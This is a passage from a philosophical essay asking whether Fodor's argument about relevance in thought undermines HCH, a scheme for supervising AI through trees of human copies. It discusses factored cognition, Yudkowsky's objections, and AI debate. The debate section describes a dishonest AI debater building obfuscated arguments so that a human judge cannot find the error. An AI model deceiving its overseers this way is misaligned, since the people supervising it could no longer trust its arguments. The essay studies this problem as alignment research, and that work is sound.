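Carruthers replies that people already do something similar when they decide whether to believe what others tell them. Very young children reject the claim that fish live in trees, though they will reason from it in a game of pretend. To check the claim that buffaloes are dangerous, a person can search their memory for beliefs about buffaloes and about harmless things, and see whether any conflict with it. Meanwhile the modules draw inferences from the claim, and each inference can start another search.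 To account for simplicity and scope, Carruthers borrows the principle, from Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson's theory of conversation, that listeners look for the interpretation that gives them the most information for the least effort.

This procedure could find the link between the coffee and the vote. A search on the brand brings up the boycott and the friend's purchase. These imply that the friend is not a decent person, and a search on the friend brings up their advice about the election. No step requires surveying everything the drinker believes.

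But the same searches also bring up the price of the coffee and the friend's birthday. If every search returned 20 beliefs and each of those started another search, the third round would return 8,000. Carruthers answers, again drawing on Sperber and Wilson, that people begin with whatever is most accessible and stop once the results are relevant enough. That is plausible for conversation, where the speaker is trying to make the relevant interpretation easy to find. Nobody has arranged the facts about an open moral question in this way, so the most accessible considerations may not be the most important. Carruthers says that he is only sketching a direction for research, and that a solution would require a working computational model of the human mind.

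### Specialists that compete for attention

The psychologist Howard Gardner objected in his 1985 commentary on Fodor's précis that modules might not need a supervisor. A lawyer uses linguistic, logical and social abilities together, and Gardner thought these abilities could cooperate without a supervisor, much as people do. He recommended finding out how much such cooperation could explain before assuming there is a central processor. Fodor replied that he wasn't clear which of his claims Gardner disliked.

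Shanahan and Baars describe a mechanism that would make this kind of cooperation possible. They think the usual question of how a process finds the information relevant to it wrongly assumes that the process itself has to do the finding. In Baars's global workspace theory, the brain contains many specialist processes that run at the same time, mostly unconsciously, and compete for access to a workspace of limited capacity. The winner's information goes to all the specialists, some of them respond to it, and the competition starts again. This produces a single train of thought supported by a large amount of parallel work.

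Their example is a person who thinks an inkblot looks like an elephant. As they read Fodor, a central process would have to check whether the blot is a face, then a butterfly, and so on until it reached elephants. In their own account, one specialist is always ready to respond to elephant shapes, and this blot sets it off. In a working program, each specialist could assign a number to its own relevance, and a selector could pick the highest. The selector would only have to compare numbers and would need no information about elephants.

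Brain imaging gives some support to the idea of broadcasting. Dehaene and colleagues (2001) showed people written words, masking some so that people were not conscious of them. The masked words activated only the areas that process the sight of words, but the same words, when seen consciously, also activated wide areas at the front and top of the brain. This suggests that conscious information spreads widely, but it does not show that the specialists are good at judging what is relevant.

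Shanahan and Baars turn to computer models of analogy because Fodor considered analogy the purest case of isotropic thinking. The hard part is retrieval, or finding the item in memory that usefully resembles the present problem. A model called MAC/FAC ("many are called, few are chosen") first applies a crude test that takes little computation to everything in memory, then compares the structure of the few items that pass with the structure of the problem. The comparisons are independent, so with enough processors they can all happen at once, and a larger memory need not take longer to search. Another model, ARCS, scales less well. In the worst case, its work on an ordinary serial computer grows with the square of the number of stored items. Shanahan and Baars admit that ARCS gives their argument only modest support.

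MAC/FAC is good evidence that retrieval from a large memory can be fast. But its speed comes from the crude first test, which may reject analogies that don't look promising at first before they reach the second stage, and those are the cases that most interested Fodor.

The specialists' ratings raise the same problem. Whether a fact is relevant depends on other beliefs, which the specialist that holds the fact may lack. If the theory of natural selection entered the workspace, a specialist in the physics of the sun would presumably rate its own relevance low, because nothing in the theory mentions the sun.

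Broadcasting can help with this. If another specialist contributes the thought that natural selection takes a very long time, the solar specialist can reply that the sun may not have shone for long enough. Each specialist then has to recognise only one step of the connection. However, each step has to win the competition, and an unexciting remark about timescales might lose to something more striking.

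Shanahan and Baars conclude that their architecture dissolves the frame problem, which seems too strong. They show that a system can bring any of its information to bear on a question without a central part that searches all of it. But whether it brings up the right information depends on how well the specialists rate themselves, and Shanahan and Baars say little about that.

### Stopping early

Shanahan and Baars also retell a story by Dennett about a robot that has to fetch an object from a room. The object is on a wagon with a bomb. The first robot pulls the wagon out without realising that the bomb will come too. The designers build a second robot that works out all the consequences of an action before it acts. It has just proved that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, and is starting a proof about how many times the wheels will turn, when the bomb goes off. The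 third robot is built to consider only relevant consequences, but it is still listing the thousands it has found to be irrelevant when the bomb explodes.

Shanahan and Baars call this design absurd because no sensible engineer would make a robot go through irrelevant facts one at a time. But a robot with many specialist processes running in parallel must also act at some point, and its designers must decide when.

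The usual reply appeals to bounded rationality, Simon's idea that a reasoner with limited time does well to settle for an answer that is good enough. The "sleeping dog" strategy applies this idea by leaving most of a robot's database alone, and people apparently do much the same. McClamrock says his views on politics have never affected his judgement of whether the Celtics will beat the spread, although he doesn't deny that they could.

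He also cites a problem that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used. In a city where 85% of the cabs are green and 15% are blue, a cab is involved in a hit-and-run at night. A witness says it was blue, and tests show that the witness identifies the colour correctly 80% of the time. Most people conclude that the cab was probably blue. But the chance that a cab is green and the witness calls it blue is 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.17, and the chance that it is blue and the witness calls it blue is 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.12. Given the witness's report, the probability that the cab was blue is therefore 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.17), or about 41%. People ignore the proportions of the two colours even though the question states them.

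McClamrock concludes that belief formation may be holistic as an ideal but "grossly local" in practice. If so, a theory of how people actually think need not explain perfect sensitivity to all their beliefs, because people don't have it.

Fodor's reply to McDermott still applies, because we can't infer from human limits where a reasoner should stop considering further beliefs. Shanahan and Baars agree with Fodor here, and call the appeal to human fallibility a "red herring". We still need to explain how people ever manage to pick out what is relevant. The cab problem also gives Fodor some support, because people stop before considering the proportions and get the wrong answer.

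People's records of their past decisions may provide a better answer to Fodor than the appeal to human limits. If someone finds that thinking for more than an hour changed the outcome only once in fifty times, they have a reason to stop after an hour, even though they don't know what they have left out. They don't have to judge the relevance of each belief. This works best where people find out whether they were right, as chess players do when they lose. The record is a weaker guide on open moral questions, where a person can learn how often further thought changed their mind but not how often it improved their answer.

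### Properties of the whole system

These replies mainly concern relevance, and so isotropy. Fodor's Quinean claim raises a different difficulty, because a belief's effect on simplicity varies with the plan or theory it joins. Ludwig and Schneider (2008), in *Fodor's Challenge to the Classical Computational Theory of Mind*, answer Fodor's 2000 version of this argument.

Fodor thought that if the local features of a sentence determined how much the belief it expresses complicates a theory, that belief would add the same amount of complexity to every theory. But a belief can complicate one theory more than another, so he concluded that thinking cannot consist of computations on those features.

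Ludwig and Schneider reply that Fodor confused a constant contribution with a constant effect. A gram of matter is the same everywhere, but adding it to the moon makes almost no difference to the moon's size, while adding it to a star on the brink of collapse might make an enormous difference. In another of their examples, the complexity of a shape is the number of its sides. Adding a square to a six-sided shape can leave only four sides, whereas adding the same square to a different shape can increase the number. The effect depends on how the square fits with the existing shape.

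Fodor's own book contains a similar example. Whether adding the sentence "John loves Mary" to a text makes its total number of words odd or even depends on the text. Fodor accepted that the sentence contributes three words to any text, but denied that simplicity works in the same way. Ludwig and Schneider point out that he had defined the simplicity of a belief as whatever determines how much it complicates any theory it joins. By that definition, a belief's simplicity stays the same from one theory to another, so the argument defeats itself.

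They don't claim to have shown that thinking is computation, which they regard as an empirical question. Their target is Fodor's claim to have ruled it out in advance. (Language models have since given people a more practical reason to doubt his pessimism about machines.)

The word-counting example also shows that people can find out a property of the whole without any of them seeing the whole. If 100 readers each take one page of a book and report only whether it has an odd or even number of words, someone who collects the reports can work out whether the book's total is odd or even. This division works when each reader can tell in advance what to report. It is much harder to find out in this way whether the book contradicts itself, because a sentence on page 3 might conflict with one on page 80, and neither reader would know to mention it.

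Ludwig and Schneider leave the problem of relevance open, though they think that further research may solve it. Most of the other replies also leave some version of this problem unsolved:

| Reply | What it explains | What it leaves unexplained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| McClamrock: local processes receive hypotheses from elsewhere | How a process that consults little can be sensitive to any belief | What selects the hypothesis, once central cognition is itself divided |
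| Carruthers: modules accept any content, and language combines their results | How thoughts about different subjects can meet, and how a chain of searches can link remote beliefs | Which of the many search results to follow, and what counts as relevant enough |
| Shanahan and Baars: specialists compete to broadcast | How information can reach a question without a central search | How a specialist can rate its own relevance when this depends on beliefs it lacks |
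| Bounded rationality and "sleeping dogs" | Why a reasoner may stop before considering everything | Where to stop, especially when nobody learns which answers were right |
| Ludwig and Schneider: a constant contribution can have varying effects | How fixed features of beliefs could determine the simplicity of a whole theory | How a reasoner finds the relevant beliefs in time |

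## Whether the argument carries over to a tree of human copies

Nobody seems to have applied Fodor's argument to HCH by name, but several critics of HCH have raised similar worries in other words. Combining their objections with Fodor's premises gives an argument that the tree must fail on open moral questions:

1. What a person should believe about an open moral question may depend on anything they believe or could find out, and on how well each answer fits with all their beliefs (moral belief revision is isotropic and Quinean).
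2. A node can use only the question it receives, what Hugh believed before the procedure began, and the answers to its own subquestions.
3. Nobody can settle what is relevant before asking, so a node can't be sure that its questions and replies contain everything that matters.
4. Therefore, some considerations that matter never reach the node that needs them.
5. Therefore, the tree's answer falls short of Hugh's best judgement.

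Statement 4 does not follow from the three premises before it. The tree may find everything important even if it can't be sure that it has. The premises show only that it may miss something important, which is also true of a person thinking alone. To prove that the tree must fail, a critic would have to show that it misses more than such a person would, or so much that its answers are useless.

The argument also infers the limits of the tree from the limits of each node. Every node in HCH is a local process in McClamrock's sense, but the tree need not be, just as a tax office can use more files than any single clerk has read.

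### What a node can draw on

The premise about moral belief seems right, at least for anyone who accepts reflective equilibrium as the standard, because whether someone's views fit together depends on the whole set. Even believing that only pleasure and suffering matter wouldn't settle in advance which facts are relevant, since almost any fact could bear on which creatures can suffer and what makes them suffer. Whether only pleasure and suffering matter is also an open moral question.

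The premise about nodes needs more care, because a node is a whole person, not a module. A module has no access to most of what the person knows, but a copy of Hugh can use anything Hugh knew at the start. If Hugh had the coffee drinker's beliefs, a single node could connect the brand of coffee to the vote on its own. Fodor's argument gives no reason to expect failure on questions that Hugh could settle in 15 minutes from what he already believes.

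A node lacks only what the other nodes have found out since the start. This is nothing at first, but it grows as the tree works. In a ten-level tree of about 1.1 billion nodes, for example, each node might read only ten replies. The new findings matter because Hugh's existing beliefs and 15 minutes of thought presumably do not settle an open moral question. Fodor's argument therefore still applies to what the tree learns, but not to the large stock of knowledge that all the copies share.

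However, having knowledge doesn't guarantee using it, as the researcher Wei Dai pointed out about translation. Much of what a translator knows about a language is unconscious, and the translator needs to see a whole sentence in context to use it. If copies of the translator each receive only a word or two, they can't use much of what they know, and they may not even notice that the sentence is ambiguous.

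Dai worried that divided copies would misunderstand what a user wants, and moral reactions seem to raise a similar problem. Most people who hear about a surgeon who kills one patient for his organs to save five others are immediately sure that this is wrong. One node might list the patients with suitable organs and another might work out how many lives those organs would save, but neither would have that reaction. The node that receives their answers would have it only if the answers made clear that the donor was alive and well.

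This problem is worst when each copy sees very little, as in the versions of Christiano's scheme that Dai had in mind. A copy that can read a page or two would often see enough of a case to react to it. Christiano told Dai that his own approach might cause moral progress to slow relative to other kinds of progress, because people couldn't automate it. He was aiming for AI that could discuss this risk sensibly and act reasonably given its limits, which is a lower standard than capturing a person's enlightened judgement.

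### House-hunting with clones

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave an example in which dividing a decision works well. She imagined buying a house and choosing among hundreds of cities, each with dozens of neighbourhoods, based on dozens of features such as safety and price. With enough time, she would examine every neighbourhood herself. With enough clones, she could send each one to check one feature of one neighbourhood. Other clones would combine the reports on each neighbourhood into an overall judgement, and others would compare the neighbourhoods in pairs until one was left. With 300 cities, 30 neighbourhoods in each and 20 features, 180,000 clones would check features, 9,000 would judge neighbourhoods, and 14 rounds of comparison would produce a winner.

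The researcher John Wentworth replied that this basically assumes problems factor, meaning that people can split them into manageable parts. Cotra agreed that her hopes for supervising AI this way depend on such an assumption.

The assumption holds for the house because Cotra knows which features she cares about before the clones set out. Real buyers often learn what they care about while looking. A clone who visits a lakeside town might realise that she wants to live near water, which was not on the list. The clones in other cities would go on ignoring lakes unless the news reached Cotra and she restarted the search. People often disagree about which features matter to an open moral question, so discoveries like this would probably be common when the clones work on one.

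### Thinking by subquestions

Cotra could start the search again, and people often revise their questions. Rafael Harth, who wrote a series of essays on factored cognition, points out that ordinary thought also proceeds by subquestions. People use them to multiply two-digit numbers in their heads, but also to solve less orderly problems. Someone choosing a present for a friend might ask what her hobbies are, and later what she has complained about. They don't plan all these questions in advance, because each depends on the answers so far.

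A node can think like this too, by asking a question, reading the answer and then deciding what to ask next. Nobody can settle what is relevant before asking, but a node doesn't have to, because it can find out as it goes along.

Harth nevertheless became more doubtful about HCH as he wrote. He compared a node at the top of a tree, who has an hour, with one person who thinks for a hundred years. Both divide the problem, so division can't explain the node's disadvantage. He attributed the disadvantage to what he calls the alternating problem and the translation problem.

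### The alternating problem

The lone thinker can switch between asking and solving millions of times, but the node can switch only as many times as fit in an hour. However, the node gets a complete answer each time if the subquestion isn't too hard, while the lone thinker may make only a little progress.

Whether this is a good trade depends on how much an answer helps. According to Harth, a relevant answer doesn't always take a node the same fraction of the way to the solution. A student who wants to write 1/(a + bi) in the form c + di is almost finished once they learn how to make the denominator real, but someone trying to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes would gain almost nothing from learning the best known result about gaps between primes.

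He suggests instead that each answer adds a fraction *c* of the progress already made, because people ask better questions as they understand more. If f(t) is the progress after *t* questions, then f(t) = f(t − 1) + c · f(t − 1). Starting from f(0) = 1, this gives

f(t) = (1 + c)^t

Suppose a node gains 10% from each answer (c = 0.1) and has time for 50 questions. Its progress is 1.1^50, or about 117. Suppose the lone thinker gains only a thousandth as much from each question (c = 0.0001) but considers a million of them. Their progress is 1.0001^1,000,000, or about 2.7 × 10^43. They pass the node's total after about 48,000 questions.

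If this is right, there is a limit to how difficult a problem HCH can solve. Up to that limit, a node can give perfect answers as long as it receives perfect answers from the nodes below it. Beyond it, a node would need more than an hour just to understand the problem well enough to ask the right questions.

Harth says the model is only an approximation, and its results depend heavily on *c*. If each answer multiplied the node's progress by 7.4 instead of 1.1, 50 answers would match the lone thinker's million questions. The model also assumes that the lone thinker keeps improving at the same rate for a hundred years, without forgetting anything or running out of ideas.

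A node can also get around the limit by handing over its work. After 50 questions, it could write down what it has learned and send these notes to a fresh copy, along with the original question. That copy could ask 50 more questions and do the same. Even if each handover lost half of the progress, a chain of 25 nodes would get further than the lone thinker in the example. But the chain stops once the notes take more than an hour to understand, because the next copy then spends all its time reading. The alternating problem is therefore serious mainly because understanding is hard to put into notes.

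### Asking what to ask

The tree could also help a node choose its questions, if the node starts by asking how best to think about its problem. Harth calls this a meta-question and doubts that the tree could answer it, because finding the perfect questions should be roughly as hard as solving the problem. In his examples, people discover the useful question only after working on less useful ones. A chess player studies several lines before realising that an enemy bishop is the main danger, and only then asks how to deal with it. Some of Harth's early essays answered the wrong questions, which he learned only by writing them.

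A node can ask for advice again later, but the new question has to include everything it has worked out so far. Harth thinks this takes too much effort to do often. He also suspects that choosing the questions may be most of the work of thinking. When he gets stuck, he needs another way of looking at the whole problem rather than a solution to a subproblem.

His objection seems right about perfect questions, but a tree with unlimited copies can use cruder methods. The top node could ask one copy about each subject Hugh knows, and have it report anything in it that might bear on the problem. A copy told to connect natural selection with the physics of the sun would have a fair chance of thinking of the sun's age. If each node asked ten questions, nine levels below the top would be enough to examine all 166 million combinations of three beliefs out of 1,000.

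Harth excludes brute force of this kind from his verdict, and no real system has the resources to use much of it. An idealized HCH does, however, so the number of beliefs is not its main obstacle. Thousands of copies would report possible connections, and the copies above them would have to judge which ones to pass on.

### The translation problem

The nodes communicate in text. If a group of copies works for a thousand hours on a node's question, the node receives a message, not the understanding a person would have after a thousand hours of work. The node also can't put everything it has in mind into the question.

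Each copy has limited time, so it can't learn a skill that takes longer than that to learn. An experienced chess player sees at a glance which positions are promising, but only after years of play, and they can't convey this ability in a message. Moral judgement may partly be a skill of this kind. The procedure could start with someone wise, but the copies couldn't become much wiser through practice.

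Messages also lose context. Suppose a node asks a question, and the copy that receives it asks another copy for help. The helper's answer may matter more to the overall problem than the node's question, but the node never sees that answer. Harth thinks a central idea in his essays began as a footnote. In a tree, a copy that doesn't know the overall problem would have to decide whether to pass on such a footnote.

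Small losses compound over many levels. If each copy passes on an unexpected remark half the time, a remark that must go through ten copies reaches the top about once in 1,000 times. If each copy passes it on 90% of the time, it reaches the top 35% of the time.

Repetition offsets some of this loss. Vaniver, commenting on Christiano's post, observed that a tree working on a mathematical conjecture might prove the same lemma thousands of times in different branches. This repetition is wasteful, but it also gives a remark that occurs to thousands of copies thousands of chances to reach the top. But all the copies are Hugh, so whatever he is unlikely to notice will be rare in every branch.

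The pointers in strong HCH help more, because a node can ask the copy that wrote a reply what else it noticed. In Ought's design, each exchange produces a new version of the copy with its own pointer, and the earlier versions remain available. A node that learned about the boycott halfway through could go back to the copy that identified the coffee and ask who bought it. It could also ask an earlier version of that copy, from before some later exchange had influenced it.

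Harth accepts that strong HCH helps with missing context, but he doesn't think it helps with the other difficulties. He gave an 85% probability that Ought would not get people to solve something like a textbook's hardest exercise using such a structure, if they didn't know the subject and had at most 30 minutes each. Before he wrote the essays, he would have said 50% to 60%.

Pointers let a human copy recover what a message left out, but a copy with a thousand pointers and 15 minutes still has to choose which ones to open. A naturalist with a perfect index to physics would have much the same problem in choosing which entries to read.

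### Yudkowsky's objections and Christiano's answers

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), asked what happens when a system of copies understands something that no single copy understands. His objections concern capability amplification, which means combining many limited agents into a more capable system. MIRI published the objections together with Christiano's replies.

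Christiano described people who each live for one day and pass around one another's phone numbers, none of whom knows what the whole system is doing. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. In it, a man who knows no Chinese follows rules for manipulating Chinese symbols, so that the room he sits in gives sensible answers in Chinese. Searle denied that this amounts to understanding Chinese. Yudkowsky thinks the whole system can understand Chinese even though the man doesn't. But then the man can't express his own taste in food when the room orders from a restaurant. Similarly, good people who operate the parts of a system can't make it act well if none of them understands what it is doing.

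Christiano agreed that good parts do not guarantee a good whole. He argued that a system becomes dangerous when something in it optimises for the wrong thing. He wanted to start with weak agents that don't do this, combine them in a way that doesn't introduce the problem, and repeat. This answers Yudkowsky's worry better than Fodor's, because even if nothing in a tree optimises for the wrong thing, its answer could still fail to reflect the one fact that should have changed it.

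Yudkowsky also gave a test case in which each agent is clever but starts out knowing only arithmetic, and can learn algebra by the end of its one day. He asked how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a calculus-based method of training neural networks. He chose this example because no everyday metaphor conveys the method well enough for someone to design anything with it. The agents could carry out the steps of a program they didn't understand, but then their good intentions would have no effect on what the program did. Christiano answered that the way to settle this was to run experiments. He thought such systems could do things that seemed to him even harder, and he traced the disagreement to different views of how far people can decompose cognitive work.

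A moral question is probably easier than this for a tree, because Hugh already has concepts such as harm and fairness and doesn't need to learn the subject from scratch. Yudkowsky's comparison with Go is more worrying. Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo could improve on its own play because the rules of Go determine who has won. Yudkowsky imagines a different program, which improves somewhat the longer it runs, but only up to a limit. Developers can't get past that limit by training a second program to predict the moves the first would eventually choose and running the second for longer, because nothing outside the programs indicates whether the moves are improving.

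Christiano accepted that amplification can do no better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He expected that people would eventually reach good enough answers to the questions we face, even if each had only a short time.

Answers to open moral questions can't be scored either. If Hugh would never reach a good answer however long he thought, the tree wouldn't help, but dividing the work wouldn't be the cause. Dividing it adds the risk that the copies settle on an answer Hugh would have rejected after longer thought. In the comments on Christiano's post, cousin_it gave the extreme example of an answer that brainwashes any copy who reads it into giving the same answer.

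Yudkowsky granted that a civilisation of long-lived Christianos would have less difficulty, and that it could do "nice things". But he understood the actual plan to involve agents less intelligent than the average person, each living for a day, and he wasn't sure that these would ever invent the wheel. (Many of his other objections concern whether an AI can safely learn to imitate people, which HCH as an ideal takes for granted.)

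### What the tree has to match

The AI researcher Rohin Shah said that the comparison with one long thinker doesn't need to be literally true. For safety, it would be enough if a large team of non-expert copies could be as capable as an expert.

Wentworth gave the example of a business owner who needs a contract. The owner knows what they want and a lawyer knows the law, but Wentworth expected that an owner who also knew the law would usually produce a much better contract than the two of them together. Shah replied that an ordinary owner might do just as well after a year of studying the relevant law, and so might 2^100 copies of the owner. Wentworth thought "as capable as an expert" made more sense as a goal, because HCH isn't structured like one person thinking for a long time.

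Shah's goal suits contracts better than open moral questions, where people disagree about who the experts are. It also differs from Christiano's original purpose, which was to specify what a particular person would conclude. In the same discussion, Christiano said that HCH would be like a human thinking for a long time if all went well, but that nobody knew whether all would go well. He added that it isn't clear what "a human thinking 10,000 years" means.

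That last point weakens the case for using the lone thinker as a standard. Someone who thought about ethics alone for a century might drift into views that Hugh would find appalling and might not regard as his own enlightened judgement. The copies in a tree all start with his present values, so their lack of memory protects them from some of this drift, but it also prevents some genuine moral learning.

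### Science as divided thinking

Fodor's own example, science, suggests another reply. Science is the work of many people who each know only a small part of it and learn most of the rest from one another. Carruthers used this against Fodor's comparison of science with a single mind, but a defender of HCH can use it to support HCH. If Fodor is right about science, limited people who exchange text can together form beliefs in an isotropic and Quinean way.

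This seems to refute the claim that no divided system could do so. It doesn't show that HCH could, because scientists have years to become fluent in a subject, whereas a node has 15 minutes.

Scientists also volunteer information that nobody asked for. In 1862 Kelvin criticised Darwin's estimate that the erosion of the Weald, a region of southern England, had taken about 300 million years. Darwin had published the estimate in a book, and Kelvin saw that it conflicted with his own calculations about the sun. In weak HCH, a copy working on the sun doesn't see what another copy has concluded about the origin of species unless some node sends it on.

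Hugh could partly make up for this with a policy of review. Before relying on any conclusion, a node would send a draft to many copies and ask each to criticize it from the standpoint of a different subject, much like the broadcasts in global workspace theory. The critics would still have only a summary and a few minutes to read it, but they could catch a conflict as simple as the one Kelvin found.

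### Debate

In debate, the human copies don't have to find the right subquestions, because the AI debaters decide how to divide the problem. Harth thinks this avoids the alternating problem, since a debater can present a good division from the start.

He gives the example of a linear algebra proof divided into seven claims. The opposing debater challenges one claim, and the judge has to check only that one. One of the claims is that λ² + λ + 1 = (λ + ½)² + ¾, which someone can verify with school algebra without knowing what the rest of the proof is about. Harth put the chance that debate would not fail for fundamental reasons at about 80%, partly because practical problems might end it first.

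Debate makes isotropy less of a problem for the judge. If the age of the sun undermines one side's case, the other side has a reason to bring it up. But the judge must still decide how much it matters in light of everything else they believe, which is the Quinean part of the difficulty.

In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described a serious weakness of debate, the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can give an argument with so many steps that the honest debater can't find the error, even though they know there is one. Suppose a very large number is the product of two primes that nobody knows. Quick tests can establish that the number isn't prime without revealing its factors. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime, and splits this into two claims, that it has no factor in the lower half of the possible range and none in the upper half. One of these claims is false,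 but the honest debater can't tell which. After 20 rounds of halving, there are about a million ranges, and the honest debater has to guess which one the judge should check.

In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a partial solution called the prover-estimator protocol. One AI, the prover, divides a claim into subclaims. Another, the estimator, assigns each a probability, and the prover has to challenge the estimates. The estimator therefore doesn't have to find the false step. In the example, it could give every range the same small chance of containing a factor, and a prover that also didn't know the factor couldn't show which estimate was wrong. The researchers proved that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent, under certain conditions. The main one is roughly that, in an argument for a true claim, small changes in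 the subclaims' probabilities must not overturn the conclusion.

Some moral arguments, such as those that rest on many independent considerations, may meet this condition. Others depend on a principle that the judge finds only slightly more plausible than its denial, and these would not be stable.

Christiano has called obfuscated arguments a big part of why debate and iterated amplification are unlikely to scale indefinitely without major new ideas. He also said there was little sign yet of a practical problem for aligning systems only modestly better than people.

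Even a complete solution for debate would not show that HCH works, because in debate the AI systems find the relevant considerations. It would show that a person with little time can judge a well-divided argument, but copies of that person might still be unable to work out how to divide it themselves.

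## An open moral question worked through the tree

Suppose Hugh, the man in Christiano's description, is asked whether a man of 70 deserves full punishment for a crime he committed at 25. The offender robbed a shop and badly injured the shopkeeper, and the police have only now identified him. He has broken no law since, but he has never apologised to her or paid her anything.

The top node divides the question into four. What does someone deserve for a crime like this? Would punishing him deter other people? What claims does the victim have? What makes the man of 70 the same person as the robber of 25? An answer to the last question can change the answers to the other three, even though the division looks sensible.

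### Parfit on identity and desert

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) holds that a person's identity over time consists only in physical and psychological continuity, a view he calls Reductionism. Some philosophers think that identity also involves a deep further fact, which Parfit denies.

Psychological connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience or still holding the same belief. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of these links. The man of 70 may remember almost nothing of being 25, but he remembers being 55, when he remembered being 40, and so on. He is continuous with the robber even though few direct connections remain. Connectedness is a matter of degree and usually weakens over decades.

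Parfit argues from an imaginary case that these relations matter and identity itself does not. A person divides into two people, Lefty and Righty, who both have his memories and character. He cannot be both, and nothing makes him one rather than the other, so he is neither. Yet his relation to each contains everything that matters in ordinary survival.

Parfit then claims that a convict deserves less punishment if he is now less closely connected to himself at the time of the crime, and perhaps none if the connections are very weak. He imagines a 90-year-old man who has rightly won the Nobel Peace Prize and who confesses that he injured a policeman in a drunken brawl at 20. Parfit accepts the obvious objection that it was just as much the man's crime, but thinks this truth is trivial. He compares accomplices, who are all equally accomplices even though some are much more deeply involved than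 others.

He did not think he had proved this. A more extreme conclusion is that nobody ever deserves punishment, because desert requires the further fact and there is no such fact. Parfit thought people could reasonably defend or deny this conclusion. He said only that his more moderate claim was more plausible than its denial. He also withdrew an earlier argument about concern for one's own future, which relied on the general rule that any important relation may matter less when it holds to a lesser degree. As Shelly Kagan pointed out, someone who thinks connectedness is an exception has no reason to accept that rule, so using it to persuade them would be circular.

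If connectedness matters in this way, it affects much more than punishment. Parfit gives the example of a promise. A young Russian socialist who will inherit large estates signs a document giving the land to the peasants, and only his wife can revoke it. He makes her promise not to revoke it if he ever changes his mind. In middle age he does change his mind, and tells her he releases her from the promise. She may reasonably think that he can't, because she made it to the young man she married and not to his cynical later self.

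Another example, about prudence, is a boy who starts smoking, hardly caring that he may suffer for it in fifty years. If he is only weakly connected to the old man he will become, Parfit thinks we can't call him irrational just for caring less about that man. We should say instead that his choice is morally wrong, much as if he were endangering somebody else.

The effect on fair distribution is more complicated. Most people think imposing a burden on a child can't be unfair if the same child benefits more as an adult. A Reductionist may see the adult as rather like another person, and so apply principles of fairness within a single life. But a Reductionist may also think the boundaries between lives matter less than most people suppose, and so give those principles less weight everywhere.

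### The first run

This example assumes Hugh has never read Parfit, since otherwise every node would start with his argument. The node with the identity question asks another copy what makes someone the same person over time. This copy, two levels below the top, thinks about religious converts and old school friends. It concludes that this is largely a matter of memories, beliefs and traits, and that after many years someone may have little connection to who they were. It sends back a paragraph explaining this.

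The node that receives the paragraph has to say whether the man of 70 is the same person as the robber. By any ordinary standard he is, so it replies "Yes, he is the same person."

Meanwhile, the node on desert has replied that people deserve the full penalty for a crime if they are the person who committed it and had no excuse. The top node combines the two replies without receiving the finding about degrees of connection, and concludes that the man deserves full punishment.

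Each reply is a reasonable answer to the question its node received, but the finding was still lost. This happened partly because of the translation problem, since a paragraph became one sentence on its way up, and partly because the question asked for a yes or a no. If the top node had asked how closely the man was connected to the robber, the reply would have kept the finding. But the node would have had to suspect already that the degree of connection mattered in order to ask that.

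### The second run

Now suppose Hugh adopts a policy that each copy must say in its reply what else its finding might affect, and that a copy receiving such a reply must ask the affected questions again. The copy two levels down adds that its finding might matter to punishment, promises, prudence and the sharing of burdens. The copy above it now replies that the man is the same person but only weakly connected to himself at 25, and that this may affect what he deserves.

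The top node sends this finding to the other three branches. The node on desert now says that the man probably deserves less than the full penalty.

The deterrence branch gets two new considerations, one against punishing old men and one in favor. People of 25 who feel little connection to themselves at 70 won't worry much about a penalty at 70, so punishing old men deters fewer young people. But punishing one man to deter others burdens him for their benefit, which is easier to justify if the boundaries between lives matter less.

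A node in the victim's branch might come up with a serious reply to Parfit that Thomas Douglas has worked out in *Punishing Wrongs from the Distant Past*. Douglas accepts for the sake of argument that culpability fades as connections weaken. He also accepts that nobody should be punished more than their culpability warrants, even as a deterrent. Together, these premises seem to imply that people who committed crimes long ago should get reduced sentences or none.

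Parfit's example of the Nobel laureate may make this easier to accept than it should be. Douglas cites Allen Buchanan's objection that the laureate's good works may have partly made amends for the brawl, which would explain our leniency without appealing to connectedness. He asks us to consider instead a former Nazi who took part enthusiastically in mass killings, has shown no remorse and is still in excellent health. It isn't clear that this man should receive a lighter sentence, however much his mind has changed.

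Douglas suggests that we can punish such people for something more recent. Anyone who commits a serious wrong has a duty to make amends, for example by apologising or paying compensation. Suppose this duty lasts 20 years before weakening connections dissolve it. The robber had until he was 45 to make amends for the robbery. He did nothing, which was a further wrong, and he then had until 65 to make amends for that. He again did nothing, which created a duty that will last until he is 85. At 70 he is therefore still doing wrong, even if he no longer deserves punishment for the robbery itself.

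Douglas leaves open how much punishment this justifies. Failing to return a stolen phone the next day is less serious than stealing it, so guilt may shrink at each step. But the robber's failure has lasted 45 years, and he has had plenty of time to think about it. Douglas also considers the objection that this punishes the man for the wrong thing. He suggests that the robbery and the silence are parts of one long wrong, that of infringing the shopkeeper's rights and then failing to make amends.

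The later steps seem a little strained, because few people would recognise a separate duty to make up for failing to make amends. But the reply's strength is that it works even if Parfit is right about identity and desert. It doesn't apply to a man who apologised and paid long ago.

The node on desert can't have taken this into account, so the top node has to ask it again.

| Question from the top node | Reply in the first run | Final reply in the second run |
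| --- | --- | --- |
| What does he deserve? | The full penalty, if he is the person who did it | Less for the robbery, but something for 45 years without amends |
| Would punishing him deter others? | Slightly | Slightly, since young offenders care little about being 70 |
| What claims does the victim have? | An apology and compensation | The same, and he has wronged her further by withholding them |
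| Is he the same person? | Yes | Yes, but only weakly connected to himself at 25 |

The new answer may be wrong, but it reflects two findings from outside the branch on desert. The second would have been left out if the top node had stopped after asking again once.

### What the second run costs

Suppose each of the four branches produces five considerations, making 20 in all. These form 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs, 150 of which combine considerations from different branches, and 1,140 groups of three. If a group of any size might matter, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 subsets to consider, including the empty one.

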